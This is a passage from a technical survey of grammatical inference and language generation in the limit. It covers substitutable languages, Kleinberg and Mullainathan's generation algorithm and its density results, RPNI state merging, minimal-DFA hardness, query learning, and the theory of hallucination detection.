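If the target is substitutable, the learner cannot over-generalise, because strings in the same group are then interchangeable in the target as well as in the sample. Every string the grammar generates comes from exchanging interchangeable parts of an example, so it belongs to the target. The learner needs at most as many examples as a grammar for the target has rules, but some examples may have to be very long, because a grammar with n rules may generate only a single string of 2^n symbols. *Identification of Substitutable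 Context-Free Languages over Infinite Alphabets from Positive Data* (Numaya, Hendrian and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to infinite alphabets.

Adding a marker in the middle is enough to make a language like 1^n0^n substitutable. Suppose the target language consists of all strings of n ones, a 2 and n zeros, with n at least 0. The examples 2 and 120 share the empty context, so the learner can replace 2 with 120 wherever it occurs. This gives 11200, then 1112000 and so on. It gives nothing outside the target language, because only the 2 can expand, and it is always between the ones and the zeros.

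In *Inferring pure context-free languages from positive data*, Koshiba, Mäkinen and Takada (1997) studied another class that includes languages with such a marker. A pure grammar has no helper symbols, so its rules rewrite the symbols of the alphabet. If all the right-hand sides have the same fixed length, the class has finite thickness and is identifiable. The single rule 2 → 120 generates the language with the marker. Without the marker, a pure grammar that starts from 10 needs a rule such as 1 → 110 to reach 1100, but that rule also turns 1100 into 110100, which is not in the language.

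The class of substitutable languages must exclude many finite languages, or Gold's theorem would rule out learning it from positive examples. Clark and Eyraud give the example of a two-string language, which in bit-strings is {1, 11}. Both strings occur in the empty context, so any substitutable language that contains them contains every non-empty string of ones. If the target is {1, 11}, the learner over-generalises, and no further positive example can correct it. Clark and Eyraud observe that the more complex the languages a learner must cover, the fewer finite languages it can learn.

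Clark and Eyraud also tested their learner on a well-known example from English. Children turn "The man who is eating is hungry" into "Is the man who is eating hungry?" and hardly ever into "Is the man who eating is hungry?". Chomsky claimed that they almost never hear such questions, and took their success as evidence of innate grammar. Clark and Eyraud gave the learner six short sentences, including "the man who is hungry died", "the man died" and "is the man hungry?", but no questions with a relative clause. It generated "is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" but not "is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?".

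This refutes the claim that a learner must hear questions of exactly this type to get them right. It does not show that children learn this way, and Clark and Eyraud do not claim it does. They concede that the grammars learned from such tiny samples over-generate radically, and that with more realistic samples the program would eventually produce the wrong questions too. English is not substitutable, so the guarantee against over-generalising does not cover it.

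### A rule that reaches 1^n0^n

Yoshinaka's *Identification in the Limit of k, l-Substitutable Context-Free Languages* makes Clark and Eyraud's rule stricter, much as Angluin had done for regular languages. Two strings count as interchangeable only if they share a context, begin with the same k symbols and end with the same l symbols. The original rule is the case where k and l are both 0.

The language 1^n0^n is 1,1-substitutable. The strings 1 and 110 no longer match, because one ends in 1 and the other in 0. The strings 10 and 1100 still match, because they share the empty context and both begin with 1 and end with 0. Replacing the 10 inside 1100 with 1100 gives 111000, and repeating the step gives every longer string of the language. No replacement produces a string outside the language, because two matching strings that begin with 1 and end with 0 each consist of some ones followed by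 some zeros, and their shared context means that the number of ones minus the number of zeros is the same in both.

This learner identifies 1^n0^n from positive examples only, and it has the right answer after seeing 10 and 1100. It can also express the language of all non-empty bit-strings, which is 1,1-substitutable too, but it does not guess that language here because its rule never produces that language from strings of 1^n0^n.

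The same rule goes wrong on 1^n0^m, the language of ones followed by no more zeros than ones. Suppose the learner has seen 10, 110 and 1100. The strings 10 and 100 both occur after a 1, in 110 and 1100, and both begin with 1 and end with 0. The learner therefore treats them as interchangeable and replaces the example 10 with 100, which has too many zeros. No positive example can correct this error. Larger values of k and l do not help, because 1^n0^m is not k,l-substitutable for any k and l. After enough leading ones, the learner can always add a zero, but the same change produces too many zeros in a context with fewer ones.

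Larger values also delay generalisation. With k and l both 3, only strings of at least six symbols can be interchangeable, so a learner that has seen 10, 1100 and 111000 still guesses just those three strings. It guesses 1^n0^n once it sees 11110000. To learn the set of all bit-strings with one to five symbols, the same learner must see all 62 of them, because any set of non-empty bit-strings with fewer than k + l symbols is k,l-substitutable. As with reversible languages, the values have to be fixed in advance. The languages that are k,l-substitutable for some k and l include every finite language without the empty string, and Yoshinaka notes that Gold's theorem rules out a single learner for all of them.

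### Adding information about the target

Comparing the first and last few symbols of two strings is one way to prevent a bad replacement. *The Value of Finite Observation in Positive-Data Learning of Multiple Context-Free Languages* (Kuriyama, 2026) allows any test from a more general class, called observations. An observation sorts all strings into finitely many types so that the types of two strings determine the type of their concatenation. The learner exchanges two strings only if they share a context and have the same type.

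Kuriyama's illustration uses 1^n0^n, with an observation that records only whether a string contains a 0. This observation separates 1 from 110 and blocks the replacement that leads to 110100. But one bit is not enough to learn the language, because 0 and 100 both contain a 0 and both form a string of the language after a 1. The string 1100 is in the language, and replacing its last 0 with 100 yields 110100 again.

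Five types of string are enough for 1^n0^n: the empty string, ones only, zeros only, ones followed by zeros, and everything else. Kuriyama proves that this kind of observation works for any language that combines a regular pattern with equal counts of symbols. In 1^n0^n, the pattern is ones followed by zeros, and the number of ones equals the number of zeros.

The result extends beyond context-free grammars to multiple context-free grammars, in which a helper symbol can stand for several separate pieces of a string. These grammars can generate the language of n ones, then n zeros, then n twos, which no context-free grammar can. Kuriyama's learner identifies this language, given an observation that tracks the order of the three blocks. No finite observation is enough for the language of all strings made of some string written twice, because a learner would have to store the whole first half,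 and there are more possible halves than types.

What the learner can achieve depends on how much it knows about the observation:

- If someone supplies the observation, the learner identifies every language in the corresponding class.
- If it knows only the maximum number of types, it can combine all observations up to that size into a single finer one and still succeed.
- If it has no such limit, it fails, because the class then contains every regular language.

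A learner that knows only a limit on the number of types in the observation may need many more examples than one that knows the observation itself. Take the language of all bit-strings of length ten. A learner that has to allow for observations with up to 57 types must see all 1,024 strings, because for each string the class also contains the language that lacks only that one. (This holds for learners whose guess depends only on which strings they have seen, not on their order.) A learner that has the right observation, which has a single type here, needs far fewer. *Observer–Fragmentation–Exposure Tradeoffs* (2026) studies the related question of how the choice of observation splits a grammar's states and rules into more cases, and how many positive examples a learner then needs.

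Supplying the five types for 1^n0^n amounts to telling the learner that no 1 follows a 0 in this language. This is much less information than the identity of the language, but the learner could not have established it from the examples alone.

### Which targets each rule covers

The table shows which of the languages discussed so far belong to the class that each rule can learn. The columns for substitutable languages ignore the empty string, which those learners' grammars do not generate.

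| Target | Finite (memorising) | Zero-reversible | Substitutable | 1,1-substitutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {10, 1100, 111000} | yes | no | no | no |
| 1^n0^n | no | no | no | yes |
| Even number of ones | no | yes | yes | yes |
| As many ones as zeros | no | no | yes | yes |
| {0,1}* | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1^n0^m | no | no | no | no |
| Balanced parentheses | no | no | no | no |

Given the strings 10, 1100 and 111000, the memorising learner guesses only those three strings. Angluin's learner with k = 0 guesses the 1w0 strings with limited nesting, and Clark and Eyraud's learner guesses them with unlimited nesting. Yoshinaka's learner with k = l = 1 guesses 1^n0^n. Each guess is safe if the target belongs to that learner's class, but the sample does not show whether it does. Clark and Eyraud point out that even a complete grammar of the target would not always settle this, because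 no algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether its language is substitutable.

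## Generating valid strings without identifying the language

The learners described so far all have to name a language. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan gave the learner the easier task of producing new strings that belong to the target. They found an algorithm that succeeds for every list of candidate languages, as long as each language is infinite. The list may contain all the infinite context-free languages over 0 and 1, including {0,1}*.

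### The task

One of the languages on the list is the target, and the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. It receives a text, as in Gold's model, and outputs one string after each example. It generates in the limit if, from some step on, every output belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the text. The learner gets no feedback on its outputs and cannot ask whether a string belongs to the target.

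The candidate languages have to be infinite because a learner would eventually run out of new strings from a finite target. Identification can still be impossible when every candidate is infinite. For example, no learner can identify from text the class that consists of {0,1}* and all the languages that lack exactly one bit-string.

Two simple methods of generating valid strings fail for the infinite context-free languages. The first is to output only strings that belong to every candidate that fits the examples. No new string qualifies, because for any string that has not appeared, some candidate contains every string except that one. The second is to go through the list of candidates in order, keeping each one until an example contradicts it. If {0,1}* comes first, the learner never moves past it, because it contains every string.

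### Critical languages

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner moves past {0,1}* without waiting for a contradiction. After t examples, it does the following:

1. Take the first t languages on the list.
2. Drop every language that lacks one of the examples.
3. Call a remaining language critical if it lies inside every remaining language that comes before it on the list.
4. Find the last critical language and output its first string, in some fixed order, that neither the text nor the learner has produced.

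Suppose the list is {0,1}*, 1^n0^m and 1^n0^n, and the target is 1^n0^n. Suppose also that the fixed order puts shorter strings first and 0 before 1. Since 1^n0^m includes strings with no zeros, its first two strings in this order are the empty string and 1.

| Example | Languages considered | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | {0,1}* | {0,1}* | empty string (wrong) |
| 1100 | {0,1}*, 1^n0^m | 1^n0^m | 1 (wrong) |
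| 111000 | all three | 1^n0^n | 11110000 (right) |

All later outputs are correct too. If the target were 1^n0^m, the text could begin with the same three strings, and 11110000 would still be correct because it belongs to 1^n0^m. Once a string such as 110 arrived, the learner would drop 1^n0^n and generate from 1^n0^m. If the target were {0,1}*, any new string would be correct.

Generation is easy for this short list because all three languages contain every string of the form 1^n0^n. From the start, a learner could output strings of this form that it has not yet seen and be right whichever language is the target. The algorithm is needed for longer lists, where the candidates may share no infinite subset.

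To see why it always works, suppose the target is language number z on the list. If an earlier language lacks a string of the target, that string eventually appears in the text and the learner drops the language. Once all such languages are gone, the remaining earlier languages all contain the target, so the target is critical from then on. By definition, any critical language further down the list is a subset of the target. So once the learner considers at least z languages, the last critical language is the target or a subset of it, and every output is right.

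In step 3, the learner must determine whether one language is a subset of another, which no algorithm can decide for all context-free grammars. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore let the learner compare the languages on only the first m strings of the fixed order. It raises m until the last language that passes the test has a new string among those m. Raising m can only disqualify languages, so the learner's choice of language changes only finitely many times and the search ends. The output is one of the m strings compared, so it belongs to the target once the target is among the critical languages.

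### Why this does not contradict Gold's theorem

The class containing {0,1}* and every language that lacks exactly one bit-string can be listed with {0,1}* first, followed by the others in the order of their missing strings. Once the learner has moved far enough down the list, it generates from the language that lacks the first string, in that order, that has not yet appeared in the text.

If the target lacks only 01, every string before 01 eventually appears, and the learner then generates from the right language. If the target is {0,1}*, an opponent can hold back one string after another, so the learner keeps moving forever to a new language that lacks one string. The learner fails by Gold's standard because it never settles on {0,1}*, but it still generates correctly because those languages are all subsets of {0,1}*.

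A learner that must identify the language is wrong if its guess is too small or too large, but one that only has to generate valid strings is wrong only if its guess is too large. The second learner can therefore keep choosing smaller languages and never has to find the target's exact boundary.

The learner also never finds out when its outputs have become reliable. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that must eventually certify their outputs. A learner can certify a string only if it belongs to every candidate language that still fits the examples. Some classes of languages allow identification but not certification. For example, if the candidates are all the languages that lack exactly one bit-string, a learner can identify the target but can never certify a new string, because any string that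 has not yet appeared might be the missing one.

### The cost in breadth

A learner can satisfy the definition with a very narrow range of strings. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English generator that produces only "this generator is good", "this generator is very good" and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own learner can end up producing a similarly narrow range.

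For each k ≥ 2, let A_k contain every string of the form 1^n0^n and the first k bit-strings in the fixed order. Let the list be {0,1}*, A_2, A_3, A_4, ..., and let the text for {0,1}* present all bit-strings in the fixed order. From the second example on, the last critical language after t examples is A_t, whose only unseen strings have the form 1^n0^n. The learner outputs 0 after the first example, then 10, 1100, 111000 and so on. It only ever outputs eleven of the 2,097,151 bit-strings with at most 20 symbols.

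Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a learner has to give up breadth to be sure its outputs are valid. To study this, Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas let the learner output a set of strings after each example. The learner has exact breadth if, from some point on, this set contains all the unseen strings of the target language and nothing else.

No learner can achieve this on the list above. The opponent from Gold's proof defeats any learner by switching to the next larger language whenever the learner outputs exactly the unseen strings of the current one.

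Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) that a learner can generate from a class with exact breadth if and only if some learner can identify that class. They also considered approximate breadth, which lets the learner miss finitely many strings of the target and requires a weaker form of Angluin's condition. Under this form, each language L in the class must have a finite set of strings such that any proper subset of L in the class containing that set lacks only finitely many strings of L.

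The class containing {0,1}* and the languages formed by removing one string from it meets the weaker condition but not Angluin's. The list with A_2, A_3 and so on and the class of all infinite regular languages meet neither condition. If the learner must eventually stop changing its set, approximate breadth also becomes as hard as identification.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner already achieves whichever kind of breadth the class allows, provided it can check whether one language is a subset of another. Once the text has shown every string in the target's tell-tale set, the last critical language contains that set and is a subset of the target. Under Angluin's condition, this critical language must be the target, and under the weaker condition it is missing at most finitely many of the target's strings.

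### How much of the target a learner can cover

These results leave room for a learner that covers a large part of an infinite target while missing infinitely many strings. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) measured coverage by putting the target's strings in a fixed order and finding the fraction of the first N that the learner ever outputs. The lower density is the limit inferior of this fraction as N grows, roughly the level it eventually stays above. The learner that outputs only 0 and the strings of 1^n0^n has lower density zero in {0,1}*.

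No deterministic learner can guarantee a lower density above 1/2, even if it knows the target. An opponent can keep showing the earliest string that neither side has produced, and so take at least half of the strings before the learner can. Kleinberg and Wei first found a learner with a lower density of at least 1/8 for every list, and later that year they raised this to the maximum of 1/2.

Cai and colleagues reached 1/2 with a simpler change to the original learner. Their learner must generate from the same language for a while before it considers another on the list, and this wait doubles each time. On the list with A_2, A_3 and so on, the text already contains strings outside each of these languages by the time the learner considers it, so the learner keeps generating from {0,1}* and outputs nearly every bit-string before it appears in the text.

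The extra coverage comes with more early errors. If the target is A_20, the original learner considers it after 20 examples. The patient learner's waits add up to roughly a million steps before it considers A_20, and most of its outputs until then may lie outside the target. These errors affect neither density nor generation in the limit, because there are only finitely many.

A learner that chooses at random can reach a density of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, if the opponent has to fix the order of the text in advance. Cai and colleagues proved that this density is the best possible.

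Kleinberg and Wei showed that a learner can generate valid strings even when the text contains only an infinite part of the target. If that part has lower density α in the target, the learner's output can reach lower density α/2. Learners that wait for tell-tale sets, by contrast, must eventually see every string in the target.

### Hallucination and lost variety

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared the early and late behaviour of their learner with two faults of language models. Early on, the learner over-generalises by generating from a language that is too large, as a model does when it hallucinates, or produces plausible falsehoods. Later its range may shrink, as in mode collapse, where a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. This resembles over-fitting, but the learner can always generate infinitely many new strings, which a learner that only memorised its examples could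 not do.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that if no learner can identify a class of languages, no generator in a certain family can be sure of eventually producing every valid string and no invalid ones. This was their first result against such exact breadth. The family includes every system that builds its output one piece at a time, as language models do, even when they call other programs along the way. The result also holds if the examples are drawn at random from an unknown probability distribution.

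Few users need a model that can produce every valid sentence, and the density results show that a learner can avoid errors in the limit and still cover half of the target language. The theory assumes that every example is valid, but real training text contains false statements. Kalavasis and colleagues do not count it as hallucination when a model repeats one.

A further assumption is that the target language is on the learner's list of candidates. In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) dropped this assumption and let the examples come from any distribution. They found that every algorithm has some distribution on which, for infinitely many sample sizes, its output is almost always invalid or a repeat. If the list is finite and the source can produce every string of at least one candidate, the chance of an error falls exponentially with the number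 of examples. Nobody can check whether English, or the set of true statements, satisfies such a condition for the "list" that a neural network implicitly uses.

Generation in the limit also ignores how often a model errs. Kalai and Vempala, whose work Kalavasis and colleagues discuss, studied models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the true distribution. They showed that such a model invents facts at a rate close to or above the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. This explains some invented facts without assuming a list of candidate languages. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. These ratings can serve as negative examples, which make exact breadth possible for every list.

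### Learners with little memory

The learners above store the whole text. In *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) proved that a learner can generate with no memory if it may output infinite sets and each string appears in the text only finitely often.

One such learner takes the current example, string number j in the fixed order, and goes through the first j languages on the list, intersecting those that contain the example. It skips any language that would make the intersection finite. With the list {0,1}*, 1^n0^m, 1^n0^n, it outputs the set 1^n0^n for the example 111000 and 1^n0^m for 110.

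Once j is large enough for the learner to reach the target on the list, it skips the target only if the example lies in a finite intersection of the target with some of the earlier languages. There are finitely many such intersections, so only finitely many examples can make the learner skip the target. Each of them appears finitely often, so the learner's sets eventually all lie inside the target.

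Limited memory reduces breadth more. A learner with no memory cannot guarantee any positive density for all infinite lists of candidates. For finite lists, Kleinberg and colleagues worked out the largest share of the target that a learner's set is guaranteed to reach infinitely often. With five candidates and no memory, this share is 1/6. Remembering the last thousand examples does not improve it, because an opponent can put long runs of uninformative strings between the useful ones. A learner that chooses which examples to keep can guarantee 1/3 with one stored example, 1/2 with two, and the whole target with three.

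*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* measures memory in bits. The candidate languages are those accepted by finite-state machines with at most s states. The learner must eventually output a machine whose language lies inside the target and omits only a limited number of the target's strings. Since the class is finite, a learner with enough memory can identify the target exactly.

Identifying a language exactly can take a lot of memory. For example, a machine with only s states can accept every bit-string except one of length s − 2. To find the missing string, a learner has to keep track of which strings of that length have appeared, and when s = 22 there are about a million of them.

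A learner whose memory grows only polynomially in s can still omit only strings of at most 2s − 2 symbols. It keeps one machine as its guess, checks only the newest example against it, and goes through the machines in an order that prevents it from settling on a language that is far too large. Examples keep contradicting any guess that lacks infinitely many strings of the target, so the learner eventually settles on one that differs from the target in finitely many strings. The differences are all in short strings, which the learner can leave out.

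For machines with ten states, the omitted strings have at most 18 symbols, so there are at most 524,287 of them. This maximum grows exponentially with s, and the paper proves that any learner that omits substantially fewer strings needs exponential memory.

### How many examples generation takes

For an infinite list of candidates, the number of examples a learner needs may depend on the target and on the order of the text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that for a finite list, the same number of examples is enough for every target and every text. That number is one more than the size of the largest finite intersection of any group of candidates. If the candidates are the set of strings made only of ones and the set of strings with at most five ones, they share six strings. After seeing those six, the learner has no safe new string to output, but after a seventh it can tell which candidate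 is the target.

This number can be enormous. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) describes bounds that Marcelo Arenas and colleagues proved for several classes. Two ten-state machines can be combined into one machine, with at most 100 states, that accepts only the strings both accept. If that machine accepts finitely many strings, none can be longer than 99 symbols, which gives a bound of 2^100 examples. The bound grows doubly exponentially with the number of candidates.

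Butoi and Cotterell found a much smaller bound for machines whose only loops lead from a state back to itself. For two such machines with ten states each, the bound is 2^19 examples, about half a million. Generation can require exponentially many examples even when the languages are identifiable, as with Angluin's pattern languages.

For context-free languages, no algorithm can compute a bound on the number of examples needed from the grammars alone. Given any program, Arenas and colleagues construct two grammars that have exactly 2^t strings in common, where t is the number of steps the program takes before it stops. An algorithm that computed such a bound could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

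## Negative examples and other added information

A learner that only has to generate strings can succeed by learning part of the target language. Gold's original task requires identifying the whole language, and a learner that receives negative examples as well as positive ones can do this for nearly every class that cannot be learned from positive examples alone.

### Identification by enumeration

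Gold's learner for an informant, described earlier, always guesses the first language on its list that agrees with every label so far. This procedure is called identification by enumeration.

Suppose the list is {0,1}*, 1^n0^m, 1^n0^n, the target is 1^n0^n, and the informant begins with these four strings:

| String | Label | Language ruled out | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | inside | none | {0,1}* |
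| 0 | outside | {0,1}* | 1^n0^m |
| 1100 | inside | none | 1^n0^m |
| 1 | outside | 1^n0^m | 1^n0^n |

The string 0 does not rule out 1^n0^m, because it has more zeros than ones and so lies outside that language too. If the string 1 had come first, it would have ruled out both larger languages.

Even with negative examples, the learner over-generalises in its first three guesses, but the negative examples guarantee that it eventually stops doing so. If the target is language number z on the list, the learner makes at most z − 1 wrong guesses. The order of the list affects how long the learner takes but not whether it succeeds.

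An algorithm can follow this procedure for any class of languages, such as the context-free languages, for which a single program can decide whether a given language on the list contains a given string.

A finite set of negative examples is never enough to identify the target language. If F is the set of negative examples seen so far, the language of all bit-strings not in F is consistent with every positive and negative example. After the negative examples 0 and 1, this language still contains 2,097,149 of the 2,097,151 bit-strings with at most 20 symbols.

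A learner could always guess the language of all strings except the negative examples seen so far, which is the opposite of memorising the positive examples. It would identify every language that lacks only finitely many strings, but on 1^n0^n it would change its guess with every new negative example. A learner that guesses the first language on a fixed list that fits all the examples avoids this. Only finitely many languages come before 1^n0^n on the list, and the learner eventually discards them all.

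The list therefore acts as an order of preference. If it ranks grammars from shortest to longest, the grammar for 1^n0^n comes early because it has only two short rules, whereas the language of all strings except 0 needs more than two rules. A user who supplies only a few negative examples relies on a preference like this to exclude unwanted languages that the examples don't rule out.

### Merging states with negative examples

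Enumeration is too slow in practice, because the number of grammars grows exponentially with their length. For regular languages, José Oncina and Pedro García published a much faster method in 1992, called RPNI (regular positive and negative inference). It starts from the prefix-tree automaton, which accepts only the positive examples, and merges states whenever the resulting automaton still rejects every negative example.

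RPNI keeps a set of settled states, which at first contains only the start state. It then repeats these steps:

1. Among the states that a settled state leads to directly, take the first unsettled one, with shorter prefixes first and 0 before 1.
2. Merge it with the first settled state. If a state now has two moves on the same symbol, merge the states that those moves lead to, and continue until no such conflict remains.
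3. If the resulting machine rejects every negative example, keep the merge.
4. Otherwise undo it and try the next settled state. If none works, settle the state as a separate one.

Suppose the target is the set of strings with an even number of ones. The positive examples are the empty string, 0, 11 and 101, and the only negative example is 1. The prefix tree has six states.

- State 0 merges with the start state.
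- State 1 cannot merge with the start state, because the machine would then accept every bit-string, including 1. RPNI settles it as a second state.
- State 10 cannot merge with the start state. State 101 would then have to merge with state 1, and the machine would accept 1. Merging 10 with state 1 instead causes no problem, and 101 merges with 11 as a result.
- State 11 merges with the start state.

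The two remaining states record whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. Without the negative example, RPNI would have merged all the states into the one-state machine for {0,1}*. Adding more correctly labelled examples would not change the two-state result, because these five already form a characteristic sample, a finite set of examples that determines the outcome. Every regular language has a characteristic sample.

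RPNI cannot learn 1^n0^n, which no finite-state machine recognises, but its guesses show the effect of negative examples. The table gives the results for the positive examples 10, 1100 and 111000.

| Negative examples | Language learned | Strings of length 20 or less |
|---|---|---|
| None | {0,1}* | 2,097,151 |
| 0 | All strings of even length | 1,398,101 |
| 0 and 01 | All strings built from the blocks 00, 10 and 11 | 88,573 |
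| 1 | Any number of ones, then one or more zeros | 210 |
| All six strings outside 1^n0^n with at most two symbols | One or more ones, then one or more zeros | 190 |

Every language in the table over-generalises. The effect of a single negative example depends on which merges it blocks. Using the string 0 as the negative example blocks the first merge that RPNI tries, but later merges still produce a language with over a million short strings. Using the string 1 allows that first merge, but the final language has only 210 short strings.

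### The smallest consistent machine

RPNI runs in polynomial time, but it is only guaranteed to find the smallest machine if its data include a characteristic sample. Otherwise, its machine is consistent with the data but may be larger than necessary. Gold proved in 1978 that always finding the smallest consistent machine is NP-hard, so most computer scientists think no polynomial-time algorithm can do it.

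Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, describe a short proof adapted from one that Zhang published in 2020. The proof starts from graph colouring, which was already known to be NP-hard. A graph consists of points, some joined by lines, and a colouring must give different colours to any two joined points. The proof turns each graph into a set of labelled strings.

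Take a triangle with points a, b and c. Let x be the line between a and b, y the line between a and c, and z the line between b and c. The alphabet has one symbol for each point and each line, and the labelled strings are these:

- Positive: the empty string, ax, ay, bz
- Negative: a, b, c, bx, cy, cz

A consistent machine must be in different states after reading a and b, because it has to accept ax and reject bx. For the same reason, a and c lead to different states, and so do b and c. All three states reject, because a, b and c are negative examples, while the start state accepts. The machine therefore needs at least four states, one more than the number of colours the triangle needs.

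A graph can be coloured with K colours exactly when some machine with K + 1 states fits its labelled strings. An algorithm that always found the smallest machine would therefore find the smallest number of colours.

Dumitru and colleagues proved that the problem remains hard when the alphabet contains only 0 and 1 and the sample consists of all the prefixes of a single string, each with its label. An observer would record such a sample by watching a machine process one long input.

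Finding a machine close to the smallest is also hard. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine whose size is within a fixed power of the minimum, even if the algorithm may answer with a regular grammar. Later work by Chalermsook and colleagues, summarised by Dumitru and colleagues, implies that in the worst case no efficient algorithm does much better than the prefix tree, which accepts only the positive examples.

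These results concern the worst samples, but some other samples are easy to learn from. In 1973, Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin gave a polynomial-time algorithm for samples that label every string up to a certain length.

The way a learner describes the language also matters. *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples* (2022) notes that a method that is efficient for one way of describing regular languages need not be efficient for another. For example, a grammar with eleven helper symbols can generate all bit-strings whose tenth symbol from the end is 1, but the smallest deterministic machine for this language has 1,024 states. A learner that builds this machine needs examples that reach every state.

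### Choosing which strings to ask about

A learner that can choose its own questions does not have to depend on a lucky sample. In 1987, Angluin described a learner for regular languages that can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string belongs to the target language. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current guess is right, and if not, the teacher must supply a string on which the guess and the target differ.

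Suppose again that the target is the set of strings with an even number of ones. The learner asks about the empty string and 0, which are in the set, and 1, which is not, so the empty string and 1 must lead to different states. It then asks about 10, which is not in the set, and 11, which is, so it takes 10 to lead to the same state as 1, and 11 to the same state as the empty string. These five answers determine a two-state machine, and the teacher confirms that it is correct.

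When a guess is wrong, the learner uses the counterexample to find at least one more state. A target whose smallest machine has n states therefore takes at most n guesses. The learner's running time is polynomial in n and in the length of the longest counterexample. This does not contradict Gold's hardness result, because the learner collects the labels that make the problem easy.

Membership queries alone would not be enough for this. As noted in the discussion of learners with little memory, a machine with 22 states can accept every bit-string except one of length 20. A learner that can only ask about individual strings may have to ask about more than a million of them to find the missing one. With an equivalence query, it can guess {0,1}*, and the teacher has to answer with the missing string because the two languages differ only on that string.

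Angluin also considered subset queries, which address over-generalisation directly by checking only whether a guess contains strings outside the target. *Iterative Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* (Jain and Kinber, 2006) combines these queries with a text. Whenever a guess contains strings outside the target, the learner receives one of them, so it can reject guesses that are too large as well as those that positive examples show to be too small.

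One counterexample is enough to learn the class that Gold's opponent used, which contains {0,1}* and the languages B_i of all bit-strings with at most i symbols. The learner first guesses {0,1}*. If the teacher sends no counterexample, the guess is right. If the teacher sends one, the target is one of the B_i, and the learner then guesses the B_i whose i is the length of the longest string in the text so far. These later guesses are never too large.

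Jain and Kinber mainly studied learners with limited memory, whose next guess depends only on the current guess, the newest example and the counterexample, if there is one. They proved that such learners can identify every class for which a program can decide membership as described above, if they can also use hypotheses outside the class. The number of negative examples is always finite, because it cannot exceed the number of guesses that are too large.

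For learners with limited memory, these few counterexamples are more useful than a complete informant. Jain and Kinber showed that with them, such a learner can identify every class it can identify from an informant, and some others. The informant may label an important string long before the learner makes the guess that the label would refute, and the learner may have forgotten the label by then. A counterexample, however, arrives in response to the guess. For learners that remember everything, the informant is more useful.

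### Checking a generator's output

Detecting whether a language model produces falsehoods is a similar problem. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) represent the true statements as a target language K and the model's possible outputs as a set G. A detector receives a text for K and can check whether any given string belongs to G. From some point on, it must correctly decide whether G lies entirely inside K.

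They proved that a detector can do this for a class of languages exactly when a learner can identify the class from positive examples. One direction is simple, because the detector can run the identifying learner and, after t examples, check whether any of the first t strings in a fixed list of all strings belongs to G but not to the learner's current guess. Once the guess is right, the check will eventually find a string of G outside K if there is one.

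For the other direction, the learner uses the detector to find over-general candidates. It treats each language on its list as if it were the output of a generator, and guesses the first one that contains all the examples and passes the detector's check. A candidate that lacks a string of the target will eventually fail to contain an example, and the detector rejects any candidate that strictly contains the target.

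Therefore, no detector works for the class with {0,1}* and the languages B_i. Suppose a generator can produce every bit-string. Its output is valid if the target is {0,1}* and invalid if the target is any B_i, so Gold's opponent can move on to the next B_i each time the detector declares the output invalid.

With labelled negative examples, the problem becomes easy for every class. The detector declares the output valid until it sees a string in G that is labelled as outside K, and then declares it invalid. It doesn't need the list of candidates. It may change its answer from valid to invalid, but never back.

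The theorem gives only weak support for training language models on human feedback, although Karbasi and colleagues see it as theoretical support for the practice. It assumes that every possible string eventually receives a correct label, whereas people can rate only a tiny fraction of a model's possible answers. Until the labels include one of the model's errors, the detector wrongly reports that the output is valid. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a reliable detector needs.

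### Pairs with one string inside the language

People can sometimes tell that two items belong to different categories without saying which belongs to which. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* studies a learner that receives only pairs of strings like this, where exactly one string belongs to the target and the learner is not told which. Every string of the target eventually appears in some pair.

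Every pair contains a negative example, so a single pair rules out {0,1}*, which has no strings outside it. But if the target is 1^n0^n, an opponent can present the pairs {10, 0}, {1100, 0}, {111000, 0} and so on, always using 0 as the negative example. These pairs are also valid for the language of all strings except 0, so they never rule it out.

The exact condition for identifying a class from such pairs has two parts and applies to classes that contain neither the empty language nor {0,1}*.

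1. Every language in the class has a tell-tale set, as Angluin's theorem requires for learning from text.
2. Any two languages in the class, neither of which contains the other, share at least one string and together contain every string.

The second part excludes many simple classes. For example, neither 1^n0^m nor the language of balanced parentheses contains the other, and both lack the string 0. An opponent can therefore build a stream of pairs that fits both languages. Some pairs, such as {10, 0}, combine a string in both languages with a string in neither. Others, such as {110, 1010}, combine a string found only in the first language with one found only in the second. Ordinary positive examples would be enough to tell these languages apart.

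The tell-tale set still works if one language contains the other. Suppose the candidates are 1^n0^n and 1^n0^m, and the learner waits for the tell-tale string 1 before guessing 1^n0^m. If the target is 1^n0^n, the string 1 can appear only as the string outside the target, paired with a string such as 10. Both strings belong to 1^n0^m, but one string in each pair must be outside the target, so the pair rules out the larger language.

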